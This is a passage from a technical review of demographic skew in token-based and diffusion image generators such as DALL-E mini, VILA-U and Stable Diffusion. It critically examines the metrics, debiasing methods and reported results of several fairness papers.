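A few unusual images can distort an average, so Yang and colleagues also report Cliff's delta, which measures how far two sets of numbers overlap. It compares every number x in one set with every number y in the other:

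δ = (pairs where x > y − pairs where x < y) ÷ all pairs

Cliff's δ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither set of counts tends to be higher. Suppose three images contain 9, 6 and 2 white tokens, and 1, 2 and 7 Black tokens. Comparing each white count with each Black count gives nine pairs. The white count is higher in six, lower in two and equal in one, so δ = (6 − 2) ÷ 9 = 0.44. With 2,000 images there are four million pairs.

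For race, the reported delta rises from 0.311 with the top 5 tokens to 0.418 with the top 10 and 0.456 with the top 20. For gender, the corresponding values are 0.359, 0.394 and 0.264. Under the thresholds that Yang and colleagues cite, an effect is small from 0.147 up to 0.33 and medium from 0.33 up to 0.474, so two of the six values are small and four are medium.

However, the formula printed in their appendix gives half the usual value. It would give 0.22 in the example above, and its values can only range from −0.5 to 0.5, although the accompanying text gives the range as −1 to 1. If the researchers used the standard formula, a delta of 0.456 means the white count is higher in about 73% of pairs, leaving ties aside. If they used the printed one, it is higher in about 96%, and all six effects would count as large. The paper doesn't make clear which formula they used.

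### Turning one bird into another

CORTEX can also search the whole codebook for a combination of tokens that the classifier recognizes as a given concept, without starting from a set of high-scoring tokens. Researchers can use this search to edit a picture.

The researchers start with a finished image's grid of tokens and mark the region they want to change. For each position in that region, they keep a list of probabilities, one for every entry in the codebook. They then adjust the probabilities step by step to reduce

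loss = −f_y(E) + α‖E‖²

The first term rewards tokens that make the classifier more confident of the target concept y. The second penalizes large vectors, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Gradients can't normally pass through the choice of a single entry from a list, because the choice changes in jumps, so Gumbel-Softmax selects a single entry to build the image but uses a smooth mixture of entries to calculate the gradient. Positions outside the marked region keep their tokens.

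In the published examples, the marked region covers a bird's head. The beak gradually changes shape and color to resemble that of another species, while the rest of the picture stays much the same.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on 500 VQGAN images of ten bird species, arranged in pairs such as goldfinch and water ouzel. They changed a block of 16 of the 256 tokens in each image and tested the results with four classifiers that had not been used in the search. With ResNet18, the average probability of the target species rose from 0.016 to 0.178, while that of the original species fell from 0.795 to 0.505. All four classifiers still favored the original species on average, so the typical edit moved the bird towards the target species without completing the change.

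The search worked better than a simpler method, which adjusts the vectors freely and then replaces each with the nearest codebook entry. The simpler method raised ResNet18's probability for the target to only 0.143.

### Joining the measurement to the edit

Yang and colleagues measured a skew in DALL-E mini but didn't try to correct it. Their edit changed individual existing VQGAN images, so it didn't affect what either model would generate later. These two results don't show whether changing demographic tokens would make a neutral prompt produce a more balanced set of images of doctors.

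The doctor experiment suggests making such a change in the predictor. DALL-E mini draws Black doctors when the prompt asks for them, using the same codebook as for any other prompt. The codebook therefore already contains suitable tokens, and the skew lies in how often the predictor chooses them. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025), an audit of the newer token-based model VILA-U, also traces the skew to the predictor.

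One way to correct this would be to change the predictor's probabilities while it draws. If it gives codebook entry k a probability of p(k), a researcher can multiply that by a weight w_k and rescale so that the total is still 1:

p′(k) = w_k p(k) ÷ Σ w_j p(j)

Suppose that at some position the white tokens have a combined probability of 6% and the Black tokens 2%. Giving the Black tokens a weight of 3 and all other tokens a weight of 1 would put both groups at about 5.8%. A small change early in generation could alter the whole face.

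The researcher would choose at random, for each image, which group's tokens to favor, to avoid the problem with fixed shifts. The weights would also need to act mainly where the face will be, because a codebook entry that produces brown skin there might produce a wooden door elsewhere in the image.

The researcher would then generate a few thousand images from the neutral prompt with and without the new weights. People, or a classifier checked against people's labels, would record the perceived race and gender in each image, because the weights would make the upweighted tokens more common even if the faces stayed the same. The test should also measure image quality, include other occupations, and check that the model still follows prompts that specify a race or gender. As a control, the researcher could apply the same weights to ten unrelated tokens that are equally common.

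No published study appears to have run this experiment. The closest is *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which changed token probabilities to remove nudity and copyrighted characters from the output of Infinity-2B, a newer generator that draws a series of increasingly detailed grids. At each step, the model also makes predictions for the unwanted concept and for a safe alternative, and the method shifts some of the probabilities away from the first and towards the second. Detections of nude body parts fell from 1,042 to 182 on 931 prompts.

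The edit preserved image quality only because it was selective. Wang and colleagues limited it to the middle grids and to positions closely linked to the unwanted concept. When they removed the restriction on positions, the share of images that still showed nudity fell further, from 10% to 4%, but image quality worsened from 2.91 to 73.11 on a standard measure where lower is better.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, had a similar problem with a larger version of Infinity. They replaced the prompt with a neutral version at the 5% of positions that responded most to a concept. Nudity detections fell from 211 to 55, but the quality measure worsened from 29.3 to 52.4. Further training limited to those positions left 75 detections and kept quality almost unchanged, at 29.9. They explain that errors made early in a picture build up as the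 model continues, so careless edits are especially damaging in this kind of generator. Their tests covered ten categories of concept, including animals, brands and artists, but not gender or race.

Edits on the text side can also change Infinity's images. In *Attribute Token Arithmetic*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added vectors for attributes such as "old" to the prompt's tokens, which let them make a person look gradually older while preserving the person's identity. As with the birds, the aim was to control a particular picture.

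## VILA-U: does the skew come from the image tokenizer or the language model?

VILA-U is a unified multimodal model with 7 billion parameters. Its language model produces an image as a series of tokens, and its visual tokenizer turns those tokens into pixels. If nearly all the doctors in its images are men, a developer needs to know which of the two parts to change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, tried to find out which part the skew comes from, then retrained the model to reduce it.

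VILA-U's tokenizer represents each image patch with several codebook entries. It picks the entry nearest to the patch, then picks another to represent what the first one misses. According to *CoT-VLA* (2025), a robotics paper that builds on VILA-U, a 256-by-256-pixel image becomes a 16-by-16 grid of patches with four tokens each, or 1,024 tokens in total. *VILA-U* (2024), which introduced the model, reports a codebook of 16,384 entries.

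### How skewed unified models are

Liu and colleagues generated 160 images for each of 50 occupations with VILA-U and five other unified models, and used a classifier to label the people's gender and race. Gender disparity ranged from 0.83 to 0.90 across the six models. VILA-U scored 0.89, which means on average about 94% of its images of an occupation showed the same gender.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, later ran a similar test with 52 occupations and a different classifier. They also included some generators that only produce images. The table shows gender disparity for selected models from both tests.

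| Model | Kind | 50 occupations | 52 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o | Unified | – | 0.98 |
| VILA-U | Unified | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Janus-Pro | Unified | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Show-o | Unified | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bagel | Unified | – | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Images only, diffusion | – | 0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Images only, diffusion | – | 0.59 |
| LlamaGen | Images only, token-based | – | 0.58 |

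The two tests agree fairly well on the three models they share. LlamaGen generates images from tokens and has the lowest disparity in the table, so turning images into tokens doesn't by itself produce a skew as large as VILA-U's. But LlamaGen also differs from VILA-U in size and training data. In addition, if LlamaGen draws faces badly, the classifier may label them inconsistently and make the model look more balanced than it is.

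### Reading gender from the encoder

To test the tokenizer, Liu and colleagues ran a balanced set of labeled face photographs from the FairFace dataset through VILA-U's visual encoder. They then trained a linear classifier to tell from the embeddings whether each photograph showed a man or a woman. They report high accuracy but give no figures.

They reasoned that the encoder therefore preserves gender and the decoder should too, because it learned to reverse the encoder. They also found that when a prompt named a group, as in "Asian professor", the pictures overwhelmingly showed that group. They concluded that the tokenizer was unlikely to be the source of the skew.

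The classifier result is weak evidence for this, because a classifier can separate two groups even after a lot of distortion, as long as some difference between them remains. Suppose we score skin tone from 0 (darkest) to 100 (lightest), and a tokenizer changes dark faces from 20 to 50 but leaves light faces at 80. A classifier with a cutoff at 65 would still separate the two groups perfectly, even though every dark face became much lighter.

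The test also used the embeddings from before the tokenizer replaced them with codebook entries, so it couldn't detect anything lost in that step. It covered gender but not race.

Pictures from prompts that name a group are better evidence. They show that VILA-U, like DALL-E mini, can draw the less common groups, so the skew on neutral prompts must depend largely on which tokens the language model chooses.

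### Comparing the image tokens

Liu and colleagues tested the language model by comparing the image tokens it produced for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a professor", with those it produced for prompts that named a group, such as "a photo of a female professor". They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q, with average M = ½(P + Q), it is

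D = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose there were only two tokens, and the neutral prompt produced them 90% and 10% of the time, the male prompt 95% and 5%, and the female prompt 20% and 80%. The divergence would be about 0.007 between neutral and male, and about 0.40 between neutral and female.

In VILA-U, the tokens generated from a neutral prompt were closest to those for the group that appeared most often in the finished images. For example, if "firefighter" produced mostly men, its tokens resembled those for "male firefighter". Liu and colleagues concluded that the language model had introduced the skew before the decoder produced the image.

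However, the formula in their preprint can't have produced this result. It counts how often each complete sequence of tokens occurs. With 16,384 choices for each of 1,024 tokens, the number of possible sequences has more than 4,300 digits, so two pictures will almost never share a sequence. If no sequence from one prompt appears under the other, then M is half of P wherever P is above zero, and half of Q wherever Q is above zero. Both logarithms then equal 1, so D is 1 for every pair of prompts, and the neutral prompt would be equally far from "male firefighter" and "female firefighter".

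The researchers must therefore have compared something else. They refer to a "token-level distribution", so they probably counted individual tokens, as Yang and colleagues did for DALL-E mini. The 160 images per prompt would contain 163,840 tokens, about ten per codebook entry, which is enough for a rough comparison. But they don't specify in the preprint whether they pooled tokens from the whole image or compared them position by position, and they report no divergence values.

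The comparison is still useful even if they counted individual tokens. If the decoder were turning a balanced mix of tokens into mostly male faces, the neutral tokens would fall about midway between the male and female ones, which isn't what they found.

Even so, neither test rules out that the tokenizer skewed what the language model learned during training. The language model learned to generate images from training images that the encoder had already turned into tokens. If the encoder gave dark-skinned people tokens that decode to lighter skin, the language model would have learned to choose those tokens, and part of the skew in its choices would come from the tokenizer. To test this, researchers would have to change the tokenizer and retrain the language model, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

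In the abstract of the February 2025 preprint, the only version on its preprint server, the researchers write that the bias "originates primarily from the language model". In the abstract of the later conference version, they write more cautiously that the language model "appears to be a primary origin". Park and colleagues also found evidence that the language side plays a role, since changing the built-in instructions of other generators changed the skew in their images.

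### Do tokenizers preserve all faces equally well?

Visual tokenizers often damage faces, and how badly depends partly on their design. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) passed images containing 17,700 faces through a range of tokenizers and used a face-recognition model to compare each face before and after. Even modern tokenizers reconstructed small faces poorly. *Scalable Image Tokenization with Index Backpropagation Quantization* (2024) reports that a tokenizer called IBQ reconstructed faces better when its codebook grew from 16,384 to 262,144 entries, and better still after further training on face photographs. *InsightTok* (2026) describes a tokenizer built for text and faces, which scored 0.09 higher than IBQ on TokBench's measure of face similarity.

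These results concern faces in general. The best evidence on racial differences comes from neural image compression, a related technology that also encodes a picture and rebuilds it with a decoder. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (*Gone With the Bits*, 2025) tested nine compression models on faces labeled as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. As they reduced the amount of data per picture, African faces came out with lighter skin, while the skin tones of the other groups changed less. Asian faces tended to lose their original eye shape.

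Standard measures of image distortion were nearly the same for all four groups, so they missed most of the differences. The researchers found these by training classifiers to recognize features such as skin type and eye shape, then checking how often the labels changed after compression. Some of the apparent lightening came from the classifier. When the researchers only blurred the original photographs, it assigned more than 30% of the African faces to a lighter skin type that is rare in that group, while it made a similar error on at most 6% of faces in other groups. But people saw the lightening too. At the strongest compression, human labelers' accuracy at identifying the original skin type of African faces fell by 32%.

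Racially balanced training data did not reliably reduce the bias. One balanced dataset reduced it at moderate compression, but another left it unchanged or made it worse. The bias remained even when Qiu and colleagues trained a model only on African faces, perhaps because most of those faces had the second-darkest of six skin types. A model trained only on the darkest type reproduced that type much better.

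In a test described in *VibE* (2025), a tool for finding errors in vision models, an expert compared a face autoencoder's performance on dark and pale skin and judged it fair. But this was one person's check of one model using general performance scores, which could miss the kind of lightening that Qiu and colleagues found.

A comparison with compression models suggests that VILA-U's tokenizer is a smaller concern for portraits, which Liu and colleagues asked for, than for group scenes. Qiu and colleagues tested compression models on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels and saw large biases below about 0.1 bits per pixel, or 410 bits per picture. VILA-U represents a picture with 1,024 tokens, each one of 16,384 possible entries, so each token holds 14 bits and the picture holds 14,336. A face that fills the frame therefore gets about 35 times as many bits as the 410-bit threshold. A face in a crowd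 that covers only four patches gets 16 tokens, or 224 bits, which is within the range where the compression models lightened skin. The comparison is rough, because VILA-U's tokenizer has a different design and different training data.

Researchers could test the tokenizer directly, and with few resources, by passing the FairFace photographs through VILA-U's encoder, codebook and decoder, then asking people to label the originals and the reconstructions without knowing which was which. If the labels changed more often for some groups, the tokenizer would be reproducing those groups less accurately. No published study appears to have done this for VILA-U.

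### Retraining with a balanced preference loss

Liu and colleagues attributed most of the skew to the language model, so they retrained it. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate images for 1,000 prompts, naming a group each time, such as "a photo of a male nurse". They then paired the images with neutral versions of the prompts. This gave them 10,000 images for each of six groups: male, female, White, Black, Asian and Indian.

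Training had two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned to produce these balanced images from the neutral prompts. The second added a balanced preference loss, which penalizes the model for giving a picture of one group a higher probability than a picture of another. For two pictures with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the loss uses their odds ratio:

OR = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)]

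s = OR ÷ (1 + OR)

loss = log[1 + (s − ½)²]

If the odds are equal, s is ½ and the loss is zero. If one picture has nine times the odds of the other, s is 0.9 or 0.1 and the loss is about 0.15 in both cases. The loss therefore pushes towards balance from both sides, unlike a steering vector of fixed strength.

The loss has two weaknesses. It compares individual training pictures, while output bias depends on all the pictures a model might generate. A model could give one picture of a man and one of a woman equal probability and still generate mostly men. The odds ratio can also become very large. If each of a picture's 1,024 tokens is 1% more probable than the matching token in another picture, the whole picture is more than 26,000 times as probable. At such ratios the loss is almost flat, so training on it does very little to correct the imbalance. Averaging the probabilities over the tokens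 would avoid this, but the preprint doesn't specify whether the researchers did so.

### What changed, and what else changed

Liu and colleagues compared the new loss with ordinary fine-tuning, with a prompt that asked for diversity, and with training the model to recognize people's gender or race in the same images. The table gives VILA-U's disparities and an automatic image quality score, where higher is better.

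| Aim | Method | Gender | Race | Combined | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Gender | Reworded prompt | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Gender | Recognition training | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Gender | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Gender | Balanced preference loss | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Race | Recognition training | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
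| Race | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Race | Balanced preference loss | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Both | Reworded prompt | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Both | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Both | Balanced preference loss | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Retraining narrowed the average gender split from 94/6 to about 62/38, a disparity of 0.25. With 160 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced model would show a disparity of about 0.06 by chance, so some skew remained. The test occupations came from a separate set of prompts, so the model had not just memorized a correction for each one.

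Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on balanced images. The new loss lowered gender disparity only from 0.27 to 0.25, and the table has no margins of error. When only race was targeted, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better. When both race and gender were targeted, the new loss did better on race and worse on gender. In the gender experiment, the new loss raised the Inception score, which is higher when images are both recognizable and varied, from 1.85 to 2.10.

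The original model's race disparity of 0.48 is 96% of the maximum of 0.5 for four groups, even though it is much lower than the gender disparity of 0.89. The combined score of 0.24 is also 96% of its maximum. A race disparity of 0.48 means that 97% of the pictures for an occupation show the same race, if the remaining pictures are split evenly among the other three.

Correcting gender with the balanced preference loss raised race disparity slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50, which means that virtually all the pictures for each occupation showed one race. The combined score is consistent with this. If every picture for an occupation shows the same race and the gender gap averages 0.25, the combined disparity should be (0.25 + 6) ÷ 28 = 0.22, which matches the table. So the retrained model drew both men and women, but almost all the people it drew for a given occupation had the same perceived race.

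The 0.51 for ordinary fine-tuning is above the maximum the published formula allows, so it must be a misprint or come from a different calculation. The increases in race disparity are small enough that they could be noise, but correcting gender clearly did not reduce race disparity.

In the gender experiment, both kinds of retraining lowered image quality from 0.84 to 0.77, so the new loss didn't cause the drop. The match between picture and prompt also fell slightly, from 28.24 to 27.74. Rewording the prompt left gender disparity much higher, at 0.56, but lowered quality only to 0.82 and slightly improved the match with the prompt. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the retrained model still followed prompts that specified a gender, or whether it became worse at answering questions about images.

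They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on TokenFlow, another unified model. It reduced gender disparity from 0.84 to 0.55, while a reworded prompt reduced it to 0.69. Fine-tuning also lowered the Inception score from 2.34 to 1.98.

We learn more about the tokenizer from the retraining experiment than from the linear classifier. The loss changes the probabilities that the language model assigns to image tokens, and this was enough to produce far more balanced pictures. The tokenizer therefore doesn't prevent VILA-U from drawing men and women in similar numbers. But changing the language model could also compensate for a skew that began elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show where the skew came from.

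### Recognizing people and drawing them

VILA-U uses one language model for text and images, so Liu and colleagues tested whether training it to name the gender of people in the balanced images would also reduce gender disparity in the images it generates. Disparity fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. Even that small drop may have had little to do with learning about gender, because training the model to recognize race instead lowered gender disparity further, to 0.78.

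Recognition training transferred little to image generation because it changes the probability of a word such as "female" given a picture, while output bias depends on the probability of a picture given a word such as "doctor". A model can learn to identify every female doctor correctly without becoming more likely to draw one when prompted with "doctor".

Liu and colleagues also asked the models about the gender of people in various occupations, with a blank image and the options "male", "female" and "unknown". Most models favored one gender for many occupations. But Janus often answered "unknown", even though its pictures had a gender disparity of 0.87. The comparison is somewhat unfair to image generation, because a classifier will usually label a picture of a doctor's face as male or female. Training a model to answer "unknown" does not teach it whom to draw.

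Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models to name the occupations of people in balanced sets of images. The accuracy of Harmon, a small unified model, differed by only about 3 percentage points between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups, but the gender disparity in the images it generated was 0.90.

They then looked for the point where the skew grew. In BLIP3-o, the language model passes an embedding through a connecting layer to a diffusion model, which draws the picture. Before that layer, the embedding for "a female doctor" was 1.07 times as far from "a doctor" as the embedding for "a male doctor". After it, the ratio was 1.49. The ratio also rose for the other nine occupations they tested. In Harmon, the connecting layer seemed to reduce the skew slightly, but the skew then grew rapidly during the first ten steps of drawing.

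Zhao and colleagues measured these components without changing them, so they have not shown that editing either one would make the pictures more balanced. Their results suggest that the best place for an edit differs between unified models. A fix for VILA-U may not work as well in BLIP3-o, where much of the skew seems to arise after the language model has finished.

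## Stable Diffusion: removing gender from the prompt's embedding

Developers trained Stable Diffusion's text encoder, a version of CLIP, separately from its denoiser. In version 1.5, the encoder has 123 million parameters and the denoiser has 860 million. Editing the embedding therefore takes little compute and does not change the denoiser.

There is good reason to expect such an edit to work, because the embedding partly predicts how gender-skewed the generated images will be. In *LightFair*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured, for each of 80 occupations, how much closer its text embedding was to pictures of one gender than to pictures of the other. They then generated 500 images for each occupation. Occupations with a larger difference had more skewed images.

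But the embedding is only the denoiser's input. Researchers have made it much more neutral using several methods, yet the images have often stayed skewed.

### Projecting out a direction

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, removed gender by projection, a method that researchers had earlier used on word embeddings. If the columns of a matrix A are gender directions, the projection matrix is

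P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves an embedding unchanged. Multiplying an embedding by P removes whatever part of it lies along the columns of A and keeps the rest.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for gender (positive for male) and one for occupation, and "doctor" was (0.6, 2). The gender direction is A = (1, 0), so AᵀA is 1, and P sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. The embedding for "doctor" becomes (0, 2), which is neither male nor female on the gender axis.

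Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none of them labeled "gender", so Chuang and colleagues estimated the gender directions from the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". This is imprecise because the projection also removes what those prompts share, such as the idea of a photo of a person. Also, the difference between "male" and "female" may not match the difference between "male doctor" and "female doctor".

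To correct for this, they calibrated the matrix with pairs of prompts that differ only in gender. If P₀ is the plain projection and S is the set of pairs, they looked for the matrix P that minimizes

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) × Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

The first term keeps P close to the plain projection. The second penalizes any difference that remains between "male doctor" (zᵢ) and "female doctor" (zⱼ), and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The best matrix has an exact formula, so the method needs no training:

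P* = P₀ × (I + (λ/|S|) × Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

In the two-number example, suppose the prompts that name a gender also differ slightly in the second number. With one pair and λ = 10, the embeddings change as follows.

| Prompt | Original | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | (0.6, 2.0) | (0, 2.00) | (0, 1.81) |
| Male doctor | (1.5, 2.2) | (0, 2.20) | (0, 1.84) |
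| Female doctor | (−0.5, 1.8) | (0, 1.80) | (0, 1.83) |

Plain projection leaves a gap of 0.4 between the embeddings for a male and a female doctor. Calibration nearly closes this gap, but it also removes a little of the information that represents "doctor".

Calibration helped with classification. In one test, Chuang and colleagues used CLIP to label hair color in photographs of celebrities, where hair color is correlated with gender. Plain projection reduced accuracy for the worst-served group from 72.8% to 71.1%, while the calibrated version raised it to 76.1%. Making men and women indistinguishable doesn't matter in a hair color classifier, which should ignore gender, but it matters a great deal in an image generator.

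### Why a neutral embedding can still give skewed pictures

*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem by comparing image generation with captioning. A captioning model that has lost its gender information can write "a person", but an image generator has no equivalent because the people it draws nearly always look like men or women. Removing gender from the prompt's embedding may make the favored gender less likely, but that gender can still be more likely than the other.

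Han and colleagues checked whether their edit produced androgynous pictures. A classifier assigned a 45% to 55% probability of being male to 6 of 100 doctors from the unedited model and 5 of 100 from the edited one. They attribute the rarity of androgynous pictures to the denoiser, which learned during training to draw one gender or the other.

A simple model shows what the denoiser's default does. Let g be how far the embedding leans towards "male", w how strongly the denoiser responds to that lean, and b its default when the lean is zero:

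share of men = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + wg))

Suppose b and w are both 2 and the embedding for "doctor" has a lean of 0.5. The model then draws a man 95% of the time. A perfect projection reduces the lean to zero, but the model still draws a man 88% of the time because b hasn't changed. An equal split requires a lean of −1, which is just far enough towards women to cancel the default. The default presumably also differs between occupations, so no single correction would suit them all.

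Lin and colleagues therefore add a step after projection that shifts some of the embeddings towards the underrepresented gender. This step has a different aim from making the embedding neutral, and it requires knowing which gender the denoiser produces more often.

### Fair Mapping: equal distances, unequal pictures

*Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (2023) provides the clearest test of whether neutral embeddings lead to balanced pictures, because it reports measurements of both. Li, Hu and colleagues left Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and added a small network of eight linear layers between the text encoder and the denoiser.

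The network trains on text alone. For each of 150 occupations and 20 words for emotions or character, Li and colleagues wrote a neutral prompt and versions that named a group, such as "an image of a male doctor". The training loss has two parts:

loss = L_text + λ × L_fair

L_text penalizes the network for moving embeddings away from their original positions. L_fair is the standard deviation of the distances from the neutral prompt to each version that names a group. If "doctor" were 3 units from "male doctor" and 5 from "female doctor", L_fair would be 1, and it would be zero if the distances were equal. Unlike projection, minimizing L_fair doesn't require "male doctor" and "female doctor" to coincide. Training for all 150 occupations took 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

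Li and colleagues generated 100 images per occupation. Their bias score for gender is how far the share of men is from 50%, so doubling it gives the representation disparity.

| Version | Occupations | Emotions and character |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Fair Mapping, L_text only | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Fair Mapping, full loss | 0.73 | 0.42 |

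After the edit, the embeddings for different occupations barely leaned towards either gender. But the images for a typical occupation were still split about 86/14 by gender, compared with 95/5 before. The same network worked much better on prompts such as "an image of a gentle person", where the average split went from 97/3 to 71/29, possibly because the denoiser has a weaker gender default for such words than for occupations. The researchers did not test this explanation.

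The third row of the table also suggests that neutral distances had a limited role. With L_text alone, the network was trained only to reproduce the original embeddings, yet it produced about half of the improvement for occupations. Its errors in copying the embeddings must have changed the images. When λ, the weight on fairness, went above 0.1, the bias in the images rose again, which Li and colleagues attribute to severe distortion.

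For race, with four groups, the bias score for occupations fell from 0.260 to 0.223. The highest possible score is 0.433, so this is a drop from 60% to 52% of the maximum. (In the 2025 conference version, Li and colleagues printed the gender results for emotions in a column headed as race, which contradicts their own text.)

The edit also had side effects. For occupations, a CLIP-based measure of how well the image matches the prompt fell from 0.232 to 0.202. More than 200 people rated the images from 1 to 5, and their average rating for the match with the prompt fell from 3.68 to 3.08, while the rating for realism rose from 2.76 to 3.01. The share of images with a human face rose from 59% to 92%, which is an improvement for someone who wants a portrait but shows that the network changed more than gender.

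All these results are for occupations the network saw in training. When a user's prompt is worded differently from the training prompts, a detector finds the most similar one, and if the two are similar enough, the system uses the training prompt instead. This could drop details the user asked for, such as the street and the rain in "a doctor in a rainy street".

### SAE Debias: subtracting a direction learned from biographies

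In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for gender in real text. They passed 257,478 short biographies of people in 28 occupations through Stable Diffusion's text encoder and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from its second-to-last layer. For versions 1.4 and 1.5, the autoencoder kept 32 active features per biography.

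For each occupation, they averaged the features over the men's biographies and subtracted the average over the women's. The edit, which they call SAE Debias, converts this difference Δh back into an ordinary vector with the autoencoder's decoder W and adds it to the activation z of the occupation word:

z′ = z + W(γΔh)

The strength γ is a small negative number, so the edit moves the prompt's embedding away from "male". For an occupation that isn't among the 28, the method mixes the stored directions and gives more weight to those most similar to the new word.

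In practice, this is a steering vector for each occupation. The features help to find the vector, but each occupation's vector is then the same in every picture. As printed, the formula also pushes some occupations in the wrong direction. Δh always points from women to men, so subtracting it makes both engineers and nurses more female.

Wu and colleagues tested 83 occupations with the prompt "a photo of a person who works as a[n] [occupation]". They generated ten images for each occupation and labeled gender with BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures. They measured skew, the average share of the more common gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, skew fell from 85.18% to 83.49%, equivalent to a drop in disparity from 0.70 to 0.67.

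Across 830 images, that is a drop from 707 showing the more common gender for their occupation to 693. Two runs of the unedited model could differ by about that much if they started from different noise. With only ten images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 62% on average, not 50%.

One of the researchers' own comparisons raises further doubt about the gender direction. They replaced the difference between the two averages with the average of all the features for an occupation, which contains no contrast between men and women. This worked about as well as the gender direction in versions 1.5 and 2.1. The skew was 81.5% in version 1.5, compared with 81.9% for the gender direction, and 82.8% in version 2.1, compared with 82.5%. In version 1.4, it did slightly worse than the gender direction, with a skew of 84.9%.

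Wu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture drew on the word "person". Before the edit, these were mostly in the face. Afterwards, they spread to the body and sometimes to tools or clothing. The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies less on gendered features, but in the counts, the genders of the people it generated barely changed.

The edit did little damage in the older models. In version 1.4, the score for matching the prompt stayed at 21.13, and the Inception score fell from 16.10 to 15.72. In SDXL, a larger model, skew fell by more than 6%, but the Inception score fell from 13.79 to 10.25.

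### LightFair: retraining the encoder with pictures

Han and colleagues changed the text encoder itself by training a small set of added weights, 3.7 million for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They did not change the denoiser.

Their method, LightFair, differs from Fair Mapping mainly in comparing the neutral prompt with pictures rather than with other prompts. In each round of training, Stable Diffusion generates 50 images of, say, male doctors and 50 of female doctors. CLIP's image encoder turns them into embeddings, and LightFair averages the embeddings for each gender. The main loss moves the text embedding for "doctor" until it is equally far from both averages. A second loss penalizes differences between the genders in how well pictures match their own prompts, and a third keeps the neutral embedding close to the pictures in general. To reduce the influence of background objects such as desks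 and doors, LightFair gives more weight to the parts of each picture that match the prompt.

Han and colleagues use the original encoder for roughly the first quarter of the drawing steps and the edited one for the rest, because they found that general shapes appear early and details of gender, such as hair and facial features, appear later. Switching earlier produced stray objects in the pictures, and switching much later had little effect on gender.

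The experiment covered six occupations (doctor, CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher), with 100 images per prompt and five repetitions. Gender disparity fell from 0.73 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1. A disparity of 0.30 corresponds to an average split of 65/35. With this many images, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.08 by chance, so chance does not explain most of the remaining disparity.

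Han and colleagues justify the main loss with a theorem that equal distances imply equal odds of drawing each gender. The proof assumes that the odds depend only on distance, which rules out a default in the denoiser. Their tests suggest this assumption is too strong. In a step-by-step comparison, the distance loss alone reduced disparity only from 0.70 to 0.67, which they attribute to overfitting. The other two losses brought it to 0.45, and the step that focuses on the person to 0.34.

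They also report that the denoiser amplifies the encoder's skew, because the gap between male and female distances was larger among images than among text embeddings. The comparison is suggestive, but image distances and text distances are on different scales, so a larger gap doesn't by itself show amplification.

The edit reduced disparity less on 30 captions from a public image collection, such as one about a taxi driver reading a newspaper in Ljubljana. In version 1.5, disparity on these captions fell from 0.61 to 0.48, or about a fifth, compared with almost three fifths on the standard prompts. The captions covered the same six occupations, so the results don't show how well the edit works on new ones. For prompts that asked for two people, disparity fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in version 1.5 but only from 0.65 to 0.54 in version 2.1.

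For race, with three groups, disparity fell from 0.54 to 0.18 in version 1.5 and from 0.63 to 0.40 in version 2.1. Loading the gender and race edits together reduced disparity across six combined groups from 0.29 to 0.14 in *LightFair*'s test of version 1.5. That is a better result than in VILA-U, where correcting gender left race as skewed as before, but it required a separate edit for each attribute. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, warn that projecting out one concept can strengthen biased associations with concepts that nobody checked. They studied models such as CLIP, not generated images.

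### Which results can be compared

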